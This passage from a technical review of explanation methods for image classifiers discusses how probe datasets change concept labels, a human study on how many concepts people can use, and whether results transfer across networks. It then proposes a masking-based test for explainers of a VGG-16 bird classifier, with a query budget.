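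The surrogate's explanations changed with the dataset used. It explained "ice hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "cornfield" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12 per cent of pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent in ADE20k. Methods that use the network's internals had the same problem. Of 123 units in the network, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, and TCAV's directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

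Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the classifier's training data. This suits CUB, where the labels and the training images come from the same collection. But such images preserve the correlations between concepts that can mislead a surrogate.

They also argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They trained linear models to predict CUB's concepts and species from the features of a pretrained ResNet-18. The median score, a form of average precision adjusted for how common each label is, was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. This is a good reason to doubt that classifiers recognise birds by the attributes CUB lists, but it doesn't prove that they ignore a particular attribute. CUB's noisy labels make a concept look hard to learn even if the network responds to it reliably.

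Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants to find out how many concepts people can handle. People ticked the concepts they saw in a picture, and the explanation's weights turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes. The table shows how often the top-scoring class matched the classifier's answer. A fourth group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found (%) | Classifier's answer predicted (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) |
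|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

The study included only pictures for which identifying the concepts perfectly would lead to the classifier's answer, so all the errors in the concept groups came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Going from 8 to 32 concepts more than doubled the time people took and didn't improve their predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32, largely because 82 per cent of people preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, but the prediction results suggest that 8 is enough.

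### Do results on VGG carry over to newer networks?

FunnyBirds gives the most direct evidence on whether scores depend on the network, because Hesse and colleagues ran the same general-purpose methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The methods consistently scored better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so a method tested on VGG may look better than it would on a residual network. The ranking also changed between networks, and RISE was among the methods whose rank changed. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the two convolutional networks than on the transformer.

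The comparison of LIME with Ms-IV shows a similar but smaller effect. Ms-IV's advantage in highlighting the same bird parts is 0.04 on ResNet-18 and 0.01 on VGG-16, so a tester who used only VGG-16 would have seen almost no difference.

We therefore can't assume that the best method on VGG will be the best on another network, even if both are convolutional. ViT-B/16 is several years old, and FunnyBirds doesn't cover the larger models that combine vision and language. The limits that Ramaswamy and colleagues found are more likely to apply to other networks, because they concern how well people recognise concepts in a picture, which doesn't depend on the network's design.

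### A minimal test for a VGG bird classifier

The following test would cover all three properties for an output-only explainer, using a VGG-16 trained on CUB's standard training set.

1. **Split the test pictures.** From species with at least 25 test pictures, use ten pictures per species to find concepts and tune the explainer. Keep another 15 for the final measurements. The explainer never sees these or their scores.
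2. **Choose the rivals in advance.** Score the first group of pictures and select ten pairs of species that the classifier finds hard to separate. Give each species a distant rival as well, such as an albatross for a bunting.
3. **Collect three lists of five concepts for each species.** The explainer supplies one list for the close rival and one for the distant rival. The third comes from a bird guide and uses nothing from the classifier.
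4. **Match the masks for size.** For every concept mask $m$, place a mask $m'$ of the same shape and area at a random position elsewhere on the bird. Reject concepts that are too large for this, such as "bird". Repeat each edit with a grey fill and with inpainting.

If $\Delta_{a,b}(x,m)$ is the drop in the margin of species $a$ over rival $b$ when mask $m$ hides part of picture $x$, the effect of concept $k$ over $n$ pictures is

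$$E_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\Delta_{a,b}(x_i,m_{ik})-\Delta_{a,b}(x_i,m'_{ik})\big].$$

The explainer passes the faithfulness test if its concepts have a clearly positive average effect with both fills and do better than the list from the bird guide. It passes the discrimination test if the list for the close rival affects the close margin more than the list for the distant rival does, so an explainer that gives the same list for every rival would fail.

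| Stage | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing rivals | up to 200 species × 10 pictures | 2,000 |
| Finding concepts | 10 pairs × 1,000 queries | 10,000 |
| Scoring the unedited final pictures | 20 species × 15 pictures | 300 |
| Scoring the edits | 300 pictures × 15 concepts × 2 fills × 2 masks | 18,000 |
| Total | | 30,300 |

RISE would use more than this to explain eight pictures.

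For the human task, people would see a photograph and predict which of two unnamed species the classifier ranks higher. One group of 50 would get the explainer's list for the close rival, another the list from the bird guide, and a third only example pictures with the classifier's answers. In half the photographs, the classifier should rank the wrong species higher, so that someone who only recognises the bird scores 50 per cent. If there aren't enough natural mistakes, edited photographs can supply the rest.

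In HIVE, individual scores on a similar task had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference in mean score between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 6 points, so the explainer's group would need to lead by about 12 points for the result to be convincing. Repeating the masking test on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer would take 30,300 queries for each network and show whether the explainer works on networks other than VGG.
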